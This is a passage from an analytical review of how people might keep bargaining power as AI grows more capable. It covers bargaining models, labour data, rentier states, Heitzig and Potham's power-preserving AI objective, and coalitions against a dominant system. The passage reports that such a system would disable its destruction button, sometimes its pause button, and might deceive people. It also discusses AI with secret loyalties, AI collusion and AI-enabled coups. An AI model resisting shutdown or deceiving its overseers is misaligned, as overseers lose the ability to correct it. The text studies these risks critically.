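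A related objection is that an AI may have goals it can satisfy, as in Bales's example of a stock-trading system that only has to advise on one trade. Mohseni tested this by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, first with goals whose value grew with capability and then with goals whose value did not. Near-perfect alignment, which he defines as at least 0.9, was necessary in 42 per cent of cases with the first kind of goal and in none with the second. These figures are not probabilities, because he chose the ranges of the settings, but they show that the most alarming result depends almost entirely on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable. A fully independent AI with modest goals would still need some alignment to leave people as well off as before, unless people could keep what they had without its agreement.

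Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. If it can get what it wants without touching anything they have, $\delta$ is zero and people keep their earlier payoff. Mohseni agrees. Neither side would gain from the other, so mutualism would end, but nobody would be worse off. An obsolete analyst whose freelance work still pays 20 is in this position. Mohseni adds that people could lose without any violence if the AI outbid them for land or materials. He also shows that if people value being able to correct the AI, they need some alignment even when its goals are modest, because correction interferes with what the AI is doing, and more effective correction gives it more reason to resist being corrected.

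The law might protect people instead. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from continued trade with people than from conflict. They set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from anyone. Mohseni extends this concern to all systems as they grow more independent, because the gains from trade shrink towards zero. A law could still help if breaking it left the AI worse off, but somebody has to enforce it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's alignment, and if AI systems remain tools, people depend on how the owners treat everyone else.

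Mohseni may underestimate how much bargaining power property could give people. In the model, a fully independent AI that faces no cost gets the output of all the resources if talks fail, yet people can still have half of their earlier payoff, which they could hardly produce without resources. Suppose that law or force let people keep 30 per cent of the resources. The AI would have only 70 per cent if talks failed, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to leave them that 30 per cent. In the formula this is the same as a $\gamma$ of 0.3, which is above the 0.25 they need. The result that people have no leverage over an independent AI therefore assumes that it could take nearly everything they own while losing little itself.

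### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

Mohseni proves that, within the model, the share people get never increases when the AI becomes more independent of them, when it gains bargaining power, or when people stand to lose more from conflict. He assumes, but does not prove, that all three changes will happen as AI becomes more capable, and that the AI will also lose less from conflict. He notes that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI might never stop needing them.

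The model also divides one fixed unit of resources between the parties, so anything a fully independent AI leaves to people is a loss to it, as in a constant-sum game. If people's work increased the stock of resources, for example by building power stations, the AI could gain from leaving them more. Mohseni's $\theta$ covers human work that makes the AI more productive, but not work that adds to that unit.

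### Horses and mitochondria

Nature has many lasting partnerships between very unequal parties. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the nucleus of the host cell, and the host now controls the mitochondria. Mohseni thinks unequal partners stay together either because the stronger one still needs the weaker or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the second case, the weaker partner survives, but the stronger one decides how it lives.

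He gives two examples of what happens when a lower level is no longer needed. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do its mitochondrion's essential work and then lost the mitochondrion. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

The horses show that a party can contribute to an economy for centuries and still lose its place when a cheaper substitute appears. But they are a poor guide to what would happen to people, because horses could not own shares, learn another trade or vote for a pension, and their owners had always decided how many of them to breed. The protist case is closer to the model because dependence ended before the loss, but we can't infer from two examples how often a partner survives after it stops being useful. A fair test would also count the partnerships in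 which the weaker side remained after it was no longer needed.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The evidence about people concerns those starting their careers, whom an employer can replace by not hiring them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

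Several details fit an explanation based on leverage. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, with no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from practice, which would leave experienced staff with more to withhold. Base pay hardly adjusted, so the losses look more like obsolescence than subservience.

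But exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways. The table shows how much worse employment of 22 to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It covers a sample of firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points | Unlikely to be chance |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | Unlikely to be chance |
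| Working from home | 15.2 | Unlikely to be chance |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | Weak evidence of a gap |
| All three | 8.0 | Could be chance |

Education accounts for about half of the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them by replacing the kind of knowledge degrees provide. Employment in the more exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

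*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Remote work makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm has less reason to invest in them. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones exposed to AI, which makes the two causes easy to confuse. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In one comparison of occupations, a standard increase in exposure to AI went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Accounting for remote work reduced that figure to 0.41. The figure for remote work fell less when AI was included, from 1.69 to 1.42.

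The timing partly supports them. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He also argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that AI could later take over. If he is right, both explanations could be partly right.

Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work in the table above, the gap shrank by less than a sixth. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new staff, which falls when a firm hires more senior people, even if it cuts no junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead count how many young people firms employ, and their data run to June 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data stop at 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on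 work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such effects in American survey data for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

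Their result is compatible with a large fall in employment in particular occupations. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. A graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. In bargaining terms, she had a reasonable alternative when software firms stopped hiring. The unemployment rate doesn't measure how much she lost, which depends on how the shop job compares with the job she would otherwise have had, including what she would have learned there.

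## States and citizens: when institutions depend less on people

A graduate who manages a shop because no software firm would hire her still votes, pays taxes and could be called on in a war. Each gives her government some reason to look after her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such reasons do much to explain why large institutions serve people as well as they do, and that AI could remove them even if no AI system tries to seize power.

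Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions working in their interests in two ways. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions simply because institutions can't run without them. A government that wants a productive workforce has to build schools, and one that relies on its army can't treat the soldiers' families too badly. The researchers think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because we have never seen a society without it.

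The economy needs people to produce things and to buy them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Most people earn the money they spend by working, so if AI did the work instead, they would lose influence as customers as well as workers. Culture has also needed people, since a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep repeating and spreading such a belief however much harm it did.

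Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether one institution could make up for losses in another. Suppose AI companies earn most of the money, and the government taxes them to pay every citizen an income. The citizens can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for income, whereas the government used to depend on them for taxes. Companies could also spend their wealth on lobbying for lighter regulation, and then earn more. People could lose power this way without anyone wanting them to, if each company or ministry simply chooses the cheaper or faster option.

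### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can affect whether leaders stay in charge. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's schools cost 10 a year and add 15 to later tax revenue. A government that cared only about money would pay for them. If AI systems did most of the work, the same schools might add only 3, and the government would save 7 by closing them. *The Intelligence Curse* uses schools to answer the objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but parents without wages can't pay for them, and the government no longer gains by paying for them.

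A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood shows how far a government's income from work could fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, cite it for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity that governs how much labour income there is to tax. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the maximum falls from 46 per cent of GDP to less than 10. If the economy had also grown tenfold, the maximum would be about twice as much money as before. But a government that could tax capital's 90 per cent of income would have much less to fear from workers who stopped paying tax.

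### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who might deliberately lose paperwork. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workforces could remove this check. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group that could run a project of that size with AI systems would not have to persuade so many people that the project was at least acceptable.

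Suppose a president needs ten army units to seize power, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If loyal machines replace nine of the units, it rises to 90 per cent. These figures are unreliable because real soldiers don't decide independently. One unit's refusal encourages others, and many wait to see who is winning, so a few refusals can stop a coup. Machines that obeyed whoever commanded them would not refuse.

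Here the president gains the power that the soldiers lose, so this is one of the cases where the strong claim about hierarchies comes closest to being true. But the president could lose power too. 80,000 Hours also considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the government while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built them.

Citizens could benefit from some reductions in officials' power. An official who can refuse an unjust order can also refuse to issue a permit until somebody bribes him. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But a citizen who got her permit quickly might still have no way to object when the state did something she thought wrong.

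80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely turn into dictatorships. That is reassuring about the present, but the evidence comes only from countries with human soldiers and officials.

### An AI representative for everyone

Perhaps people could keep up if each had a personal AI system that understood their interests and argued for them. It could read the small print of a contract, challenge an official decision or negotiate with an employer. But companies and governments would presumably have AI representatives too, and could pay for more computing power.

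Suppose, for illustration, that people now have 60 per cent of the world's capacity to get things done, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. AI then doubles people's capacity, but multiplies companies' capacity by ten and states' by five.

| | Capacity before | Capacity after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 120 | 60% | 29% |
| Companies | 20 | 200 | 20% | 48% |
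| States | 20 | 100 | 20% | 24% |
| Total | 100 | 420 | 100% | 100%, apart from rounding |

People have twice as much capacity as before, but their share of the total has fallen by more than half. The doubling matters more when nobody is competing with them. For example, someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or learn Portuguese is better off regardless of what companies can do.

The share matters more when there is a fixed amount of something to divide. If 100 plots of land are divided in proportion to capacity, people get 60 before and 29 after. The share also matters in disputes. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its capacity, people as a group win 75 per cent of their disputes with companies before and 37.5 per cent after. One person in court has far less capacity than the whole group, so her chances could be much worse.

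A person could once hope to outwit a large company because people also made the company's plans. That hope is weaker if her cheap AI system has to argue against the company's best one. A company can also give thousands of AI systems the same aim and let them share everything they learn, while people's representatives would work for millions of people who want different things.

Still, nobody has shown that ten times the capacity gives ten times the bargaining power. In a simple dispute over a deposit, a competent representative might do as well as a brilliant one, because there are few good arguments to make. If so, people who now sign contracts without reading them might gain more from AI than companies that already employ good lawyers. A complicated merger or a long campaign to change a law could be different.

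The table also treats people, companies and states as separate parties, although people own companies and vote for governments. If citizens fully controlled their states, we could add the rows for people and states together. People would then have 52 per cent of the capacity after the change instead of 29, but this would still be less than their combined 80 per cent before it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a state keeps answering to its citizens when it no longer needs their work.

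### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income from a natural resource instead of their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and many think this income makes their rulers less accountable. *The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable resources to be poorer and worse governed than expected.

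According to *The Intelligence Curse*, resources provide about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 30 per cent in Norway. Yet nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, while Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes the difference to Norway's institutions, since the country was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service before it found oil. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The objection is fair, though Norway does show that a country can escape the resource curse.

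Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better pair. From 1995 to 2014, both had a resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and in each a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s, when both countries were very poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think that rulers spend money on welfare when they fear a revolt. (Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.)

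Omanis therefore became able to do much more with their lives without gaining the right to choose their ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that the same pressure would work on a government with advanced AI, because it could detect a revolt early and use autonomous drones to put it down. They point out that a ruler who gives people welfare out of fear can take it away once the fear has passed.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, after accounting for other factors. But countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways that nobody has measured. A country that was a dictatorship long before it found oil and stayed one afterwards adds to the association, even though oil didn't change how it was governed.

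Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They used country fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries, to test whether a country became less democratic as it came to depend more on resources. In an earlier draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

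This is a better way to look for a cause, but it doesn't settle the matter. For much of the period since 1800, few governments could have relied on oil for most of their revenue, so a harmful effect that began in recent decades might be hard to see in the long-run average. The two sides may also be looking for different effects. In a reply to Haber and Menaldo, Andersen and Ross say many earlier studies found that *authoritarian* countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Oil could help a dictator survive without turning any democracy into a dictatorship.

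Other results suggest that oil's effect depends on how democratic a country already was. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. In Latin America the pattern seems to be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

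The oil evidence therefore only weakly supports the prediction that AI revenue would undermine established democracies. It gives more reason to worry about countries that are already authoritarian.

AI could also have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its pipelines. AI might keep improving and take over those jobs. But AI profits would go first to companies, whereas a government that controls an oil field controls its own income. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology firms can already avoid tax by moving their profits abroad. If AI firms did the same, citizens and governments could both lose power to them.

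### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He thinks these accounts describe feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. In his view, people who believe that AI threatens them will organise against it, and their beliefs may matter as much as AI's effects. Workers who blame AI for redundancies caused by bad management may still vote for a party that promises to restrict it.

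Jedlička gives several examples of workers protesting against new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that today's protesters may be better at organising than earlier ones, because many of the people whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals.

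He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. People might lose influence in one of these places and keep it in another. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that competition will reduce these differences, because a country that keeps people in its army and offices may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. The strength of that pressure could depend on how much slower the institutions staffed by people are, and on whether rivals can agree to hold back.

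Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing riots were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so screenwriters had leverage in 2023 that they might not have if studios could make films without them. People would be in a stronger position before AI could replace them than afterwards, as in Mohseni's bargaining model.

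People might also split into opposing sides. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the industry's growth, and an opposing movement of people who have lost their work or independence. He thinks organised conflict between such groups is possible, though he doesn't rule out a more peaceful outcome. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before it exists. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a violent struggle could also leave most people with less power.

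### Votes and laws without economic weight

Being useful to a state does not guarantee people a say in it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labor of enslaved people, who had no vote and almost no legal protection. Most pensioners have stopped working, and few governments would want them in the army, but politicians in many democracies compete for their support because their votes count as much as anyone else's.

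Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their political rights after losing economic importance. But their children are workers, and workers expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would anger people whose labour it needs. If nobody's labour were needed, pensioners and everyone else would have to rely on votes, the courts and the willingness of those in charge to obey them.

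80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay distributed. Voters, journalists and civil society have power now and will try hard to keep it, and most of today's powerful people also stand to lose if one small group takes control. Ordinary regulation might be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent people from misusing large AI workforces. Strong competition could give consumers access to very capable systems. If people worried that AI might turn on its users, companies would deploy less of it, and anyone planning a coup might hesitate to rely on it. AI may also be less powerful than many expect, or automated AI research may not give any one company a lasting lead.

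The first reason depends on people understanding what is happening. 80,000 Hours warns that elections could continue but matter less if AI changed the world quickly between them, or if lobbying and misinformation distorted the results. A voter who gets all her news from an AI adviser may struggle to tell whether the adviser favours the company that made it. Each advance in AI weakens the last reason, but not the interest most people have in preventing a takeover.

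The law could also let people share in the profits of AI without working. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that AI systems run but people own. To the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, they respond that the returns from automating human work will go to somebody, and without a change in the law they may go to the few firms that develop the technology. A government could tax the new companies' assets and distribute the money.

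Kulveit and colleagues' worry about redistribution applies here too, since people would depend on the government to keep paying them. This may be reasonable in a country where voters can remove a government that stops paying, but it would be much riskier where they can't. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass their tax on AI early, while governments still have a financial reason to care what their citizens think.

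## Protecting the power of those at the bottom

A tax on AI constrains AI systems from outside, and only while a government wants to enforce it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building the protection into the AI system. The system's only aim would be to increase people's power, and a gain for someone with little power would count for more than an equal gain for someone with a lot. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gives the proposal a fuller set of axioms.

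### From one goal to everyone's power

An AI system with this aim has a model of how the world works and how people behave. For every goal $g$ that a person $h$ might have, it estimates $C_h(g)$, the chance that she would reach the goal if she wanted to. It doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people and the AI system are likely to do, and it shrinks a little with every step of delay.

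Her individual power combines these chances:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^2.$$

Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes she chooses has $\log_2 8=3$ bits of power. An exponent above 1 makes reliable outcomes count for more, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes. She can reach each of the four outcomes with a chance of one half. With an exponent of 2, each chance is squared, which gives her $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits. A choice between two certain outcomes would give her 1 bit.

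The AI system then adds up everyone's power at a given moment:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The term $2^{-\xi I_h}$ is large for someone with little power and shrinks towards zero as her power grows. A low sum therefore means few people are powerless, and the minus sign makes $P$ high when the sum is low. The number $\xi$ sets how much extra weight the weakest get.

Suppose the planning system has six hours of computing time to divide between two analysts, each hour is worth 1 bit, and $\xi$ is 1. In the last row, Ana gets five extra hours from somewhere else.

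| Ana's power | Ben's power | Options open to each | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 8 and 8 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 16 and 4 | 1.68 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 32 and 2 | 0.91 |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 64 and 1 | −0.02 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 1,024 and 2 | 0.997 |

The equal split scores highest, even though it gives the two analysts 16 options in total and the split of 5 and 1 gives them 34. $P$ stays below 1 while Ben has only 1 bit, however much Ana gains. Her gains still raise $P$ slightly if he loses nothing, so the system has no reason to hold her back, but it has much more reason to help Ben than to help Ana.

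The last step covers the future:

$$L=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\bigg].$$

Here $P_u$ is the value of $P$ at time $u$, $\gamma_r$ makes later moments count for less, and the average is over possible futures. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to the moments when people have least power, and a larger $\rho$ makes the system more cautious about uncertain outcomes. With $\eta$ and $\rho$ equal to 1 and no discount for time, two moments with a $P$ of 2 give an $L$ of 1, while a 3 followed by a 1 gives 0.68. The system would therefore need a good reason to take power from people now in return for more later.

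The system would choose actions with a higher $L$ more often, but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid strict maximization because any measure of power probably leaves out something important, and a system that pushed the measure as high as possible might sacrifice whatever was missing.

### How well the axioms protect the weakest

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of $P$ from conditions that they think a measure of everyone's power should meet. Some are fairly uncontroversial, for example that it should not matter who has which amount of power, and that $P$ should rise when one person gains and nobody loses. Three of the axioms concern the weak more directly:

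- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises $P$, as long as the weaker one doesn't end up ahead.
- *Limited trade-off*: some losses are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
- *Disempowerment focus*: adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves $P$ unchanged.

Disempowerment focus and either of the other two are enough, together with the other axioms, to determine the formula except for the value of $\xi$.

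The 2025 paper set $\xi$ to 1 so that giving somebody else more power could never justify the system taking away a person's "last binary choice". The later paper shows that if everyone involved starts with 1 bit of power, this protection holds against gains by $k$ other people only if $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$, which means only one other person when $\xi=1$.

Suppose each of the six analysts has two options. If the planning system left one analyst with only one option and gave each of the other five a third, $P$ would rise from −1.58 to −1.42. Setting $\xi$ to 3 would prevent this, since it protects one person against gains by up to seven others. Protecting one person against gains by a million others would take a $\xi$ of about 20, but $P$ would then depend almost entirely on the weakest person. If nobody could help that person, the system would hardly distinguish between actions that helped everyone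 else and actions that didn't.

People with more than one choice left have weaker protection. When $\xi$ is 1, the system could take one option from somebody who has 20 if it gave two more to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but argue that everyone has some minimal rights. A stricter rule could forbid any action that reduced anyone's power, but in a busy department it might forbid nearly everything.

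### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the system's behaviour in several simple situations with one person. When the system decides how many options to offer her, it doesn't offer as many as possible, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long list. The table applies their formula to a person whose choices are moderately reliable (a rationality parameter of 2).

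| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

Klyubin's empowerment ignores such mistakes. It would be 4.3 bits with 20 options and would keep rising with every option added.

The system would sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeyed an order. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent, one request for confirmation raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request lowers it slightly, because it takes time and she might fail to confirm a correct order. The system would also make binding promises about its own behaviour. For instance, the planning system might promise to run any job an analyst submits before noon, because she can plan better if she knows what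 it will do.

The system would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It would also disable the pause button if it predicted frequent pauses or estimated that its help was valuable enough. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system would then keep the pause button working only if it predicted that it would be paused for less than about one step in eleven.

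That figure is probably far too high. The calculation in the paper's appendix raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the definition of $P$ requires raising 2 to a multiple of that number. Under the stated definition, with $\xi$ and $\eta$ equal to 1, the limit drops to about one step in a thousand, because 10 bits is a thousandfold difference in options. The more people relied on such a system, the less likely it would be to let them pause it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or start to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason not to let them depend on it too much.

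Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that the system will divide resources equally in most cases, follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and withhold the means of serious harm from anyone likely to use them.

### Difficulties with the objective

The objective doesn't include the AI system's own power. If the system does research and explains the results, people may understand only some of them, and the system could gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as people gain power too. People's power-to would grow while their share of power shrank, and the smaller share could matter a great deal if somebody later changed the system's aim or it turned out to have a fault.

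The system might also mislead people when false beliefs would let them achieve more. Suppose two analysts would each share their data only if they were sure the other would. The planning system could falsely tell each analyst that the other had already agreed. Both would then share, and both could do more than before. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between people's beliefs about one another's behaviour and the system's predictions of it.

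How much power people appear to have also depends on the list of possible goals. A list with a thousand holidays and only one entry for keeping one's job would make an unemployed person with a travel pass look powerful. Heitzig and Potham recognise that developers could get the list wrong or manipulate it, and they describe a version that treats every state of the world as a possible goal. They also warn that errors in the system's model of people could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the system overestimates people's power.

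Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied how people affect *one another's* power, which is a large part of how a hierarchy works. If the head tends to overrule one analyst, the system can count this as lowering the analyst's chance of reaching her goals. But they don't work out what the system would do about the head, or whether it would weaken the head's authority to help the analyst.

Somebody must also want to build such a system. When Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for helping both its user and a bystander, the user did worse than with one rewarded for helping only her. A department head paying for a planning system might therefore prefer one that serves only her.

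### What has been tried

In the 2025 paper's one small experiment, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door confined a simulated person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without the robot knowing where the person wants to go. But the grid had only one person, so there was no inequality to reduce, and the experiment didn't test how well the objective protects the weakest.

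The 2026 paper adds no training experiment. Its authors plan a companion paper on larger simulations, and they call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

The closest test with real people used a different objective, for a single user. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that suggests code to programmers. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in programs written by people, then trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make.

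In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, eighteen people tried the new assistant alongside a strong alternative. They preferred the new assistant 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made 38 per cent fewer. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The paper's conference page describes these as the first results, to the researchers' knowledge, to show that training can make an AI assistant empower people in a real setting.

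The results are encouraging for assistants that leave important choices to their users. But people can like an assistant even if it doesn't enable them to do more, and a short trial can't show whether they would forget how to write the routine parts themselves. The study also involved no bystanders or subordinates whose power the assistant might have reduced.

### Coalitions against the strongest

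People at the bottom may also be able to protect themselves from a system that has no concern for their power. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. People can often prevent this kind of rule by joining forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons help because they let a weak person defeat a strong one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes that AI systems with different goals could, with people's help, join forces in the same way against any system that tried to seize power.

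Such a coalition acts on leverage, because it ensures that anyone who attempts domination would lose more than they gain. It doesn't stop the strongest party from becoming better at research or earning more. That party's power-to can therefore keep growing without harming the others, as long as it doesn't become stronger than all of them combined. Hendrycks points out that power is often concentrated enough to make this a serious concern. By his figures, eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world's population.

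A coalition can fail well before then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest party has a strength of 40 and six weaker ones have 10 each. Together the six have 60, but if two of them stay out, the other four can only match the strongest. The strongest party could therefore escape control by offering two of them a good deal, without becoming stronger. Hendrycks wants developers to design AI systems from the beginning with ways to cooperate openly, because safety is hard to add later. The designers of the early internet paid little attention to security, and engineers have been patching it for decades.

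AI systems that cooperate well could also collude against people. Hendrycks thinks a group of systems with different goals would plausibly still be less dangerous than a single very powerful one, but he doesn't think people could safely leave such a group to run itself. For people to stay safe, the group would have to keep depending on them.

### Control of something the upper level needs

Hendrycks suggests keeping AI systems dependent on people by designing them so that they can't work properly unless people are doing well. He expects this to help for a while at most, because systems that needed people less would be more efficient and competition would favour them.

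People could also gain bargaining power by keeping control of something that an AI system or an employer needs, such as electricity, chips or data. They have to control it jointly, because of Mohseni's result about suppliers who can be undercut. If each of the six analysts holds her own copy of the clients' records, the department can buy the cheapest copy. If they instead keep a single copy that nobody can open without the group's agreement, the department has to deal with them all together.

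The group then has to decide how many members must agree. If all six must, any one of them can block an agreement that suits the rest by holding out for a better deal. If four are enough, the department can win over four and ignore the other two. Under either rule the analysts could block a decision, unlike German workers with a third of the seats on a company board.

Joint control stops working when the upper level finds a substitute or can take what it needs. If the clients send their records directly to the planning system, the analysts' copy no longer gives them any control. Being essential doesn't guarantee good terms. Hendrycks mentions the algae that live inside corals and supply food in return for shelter and the materials for photosynthesis. Up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce goes to the coral.

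Most people don't currently control much that advanced AI systems need. Irwin and colleagues note that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and that other countries have to rent them. Citizens of a country with chips might gain leverage by getting their government to control access to them. Citizens elsewhere would have to find something else that AI companies need.

### Taxes that depend on citizens

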